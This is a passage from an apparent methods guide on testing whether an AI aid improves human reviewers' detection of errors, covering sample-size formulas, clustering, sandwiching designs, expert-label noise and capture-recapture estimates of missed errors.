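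A scheme could reward honesty by paying $9 × (1 − *e*²), where *e* is the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if it was wrong). People would then earn the most on average by stating their true confidence.

### How many errors the test needs

The number of errors depends mostly on how small a gain the manager wants to detect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each arm needs about

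*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the hit rates without and with the aid. For a rise from 50% to 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 errors per arm. A rise from 60% to 80%, like the one in the opening example, needs only 79. A rise from 50% to 55% needs 1,562.

The formula treats every verdict as independent, as if 385 clerks each judged a single error. When one clerk judges several, the verdicts resemble each other because some clerks are more careful than others. The manager then has to multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errors per clerk and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same clerk. If ρ is 0.1 and one claim in ten is wrong, the rise from 50% to 60% needs:

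| Errors per clerk | Clerks per arm | Claims per clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 10 |
| 5 | 108 | 50 |
| 20 | 56 | 200 |
| 50 | 46 | 500 |

More errors per clerk soon stop helping. At this correlation, no arm can have fewer than 39 clerks, however many claims they check.

Few accounts departments have that many clerks. The manager could instead have every clerk work both with the strip and without it, in random order and on different claims, so that careful and careless clerks affect both conditions equally. With 20 errors in each condition, about 18 clerks would be enough if the strip helped them all equally, but it probably won't, so the manager should recruit more. Clerks may also learn habits from the strip and keep them when working without it, which would make the strip look less useful than it is.

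Many published experiments are too small to reliably detect the effects they look for. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experiment had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one they measured from combining people's answers with the AI's. That is barely above the 5% chance that a test at the usual threshold finds an effect when there isn't one.

### When nobody has the answers

If overseers can't tell whether an output is right, researchers can sometimes get the correct answers from people who can. They give non-experts questions that experts can answer, with and without the aid, and score the non-experts' verdicts against the experts' answers. This design is called sandwiching because the AI's ability should lie between that of the two groups. Extra time can replace expertise. Wen and colleagues could score readers who had only three minutes because their questions came with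 answers from three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit.

If the aid brings non-experts close to expert performance, that is some reason to use it on questions that even experts can't answer. The strength of that reason depends on whether answers to the harder questions go wrong in the same ways, which the test can't show.

Experts also make mistakes and disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report how far their raters agreed. Errors in the experts' answer key distort the measured hit rate most when wrong outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and an expert mislabels a random 10% of both the wrong and the correct ones. The expert labels 180 claims as wrong, and half of those are correct. If the strip raises the true hit rate from 60% to 80%, and clerks flag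 5% of correct claims either way, the measured hit rate will rise only from 32.5% to 42.5%. To detect the gain, the manager would then need more than four times as many claims labelled as wrong as with an error-free key.

It also matters which outputs the experts check. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers checked all 316 problems it flagged in 60 papers to see how many were real. This check couldn't show what the tool had missed, so they also planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and counted how many it found. Similarly, the accounts manager can ask an expert to check a random sample of the claims that clerks approved, as well as the ones they flagged.

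If two experts check the same claims separately, you can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one expert finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second expert found 18 of the first expert's 30, or 60%. If that expert finds 60% of all errors, the claims contain 24 / 0.6 = 40. Together the experts found 36, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for anyone to find, such as a forged receipt that looks genuine to both experts.
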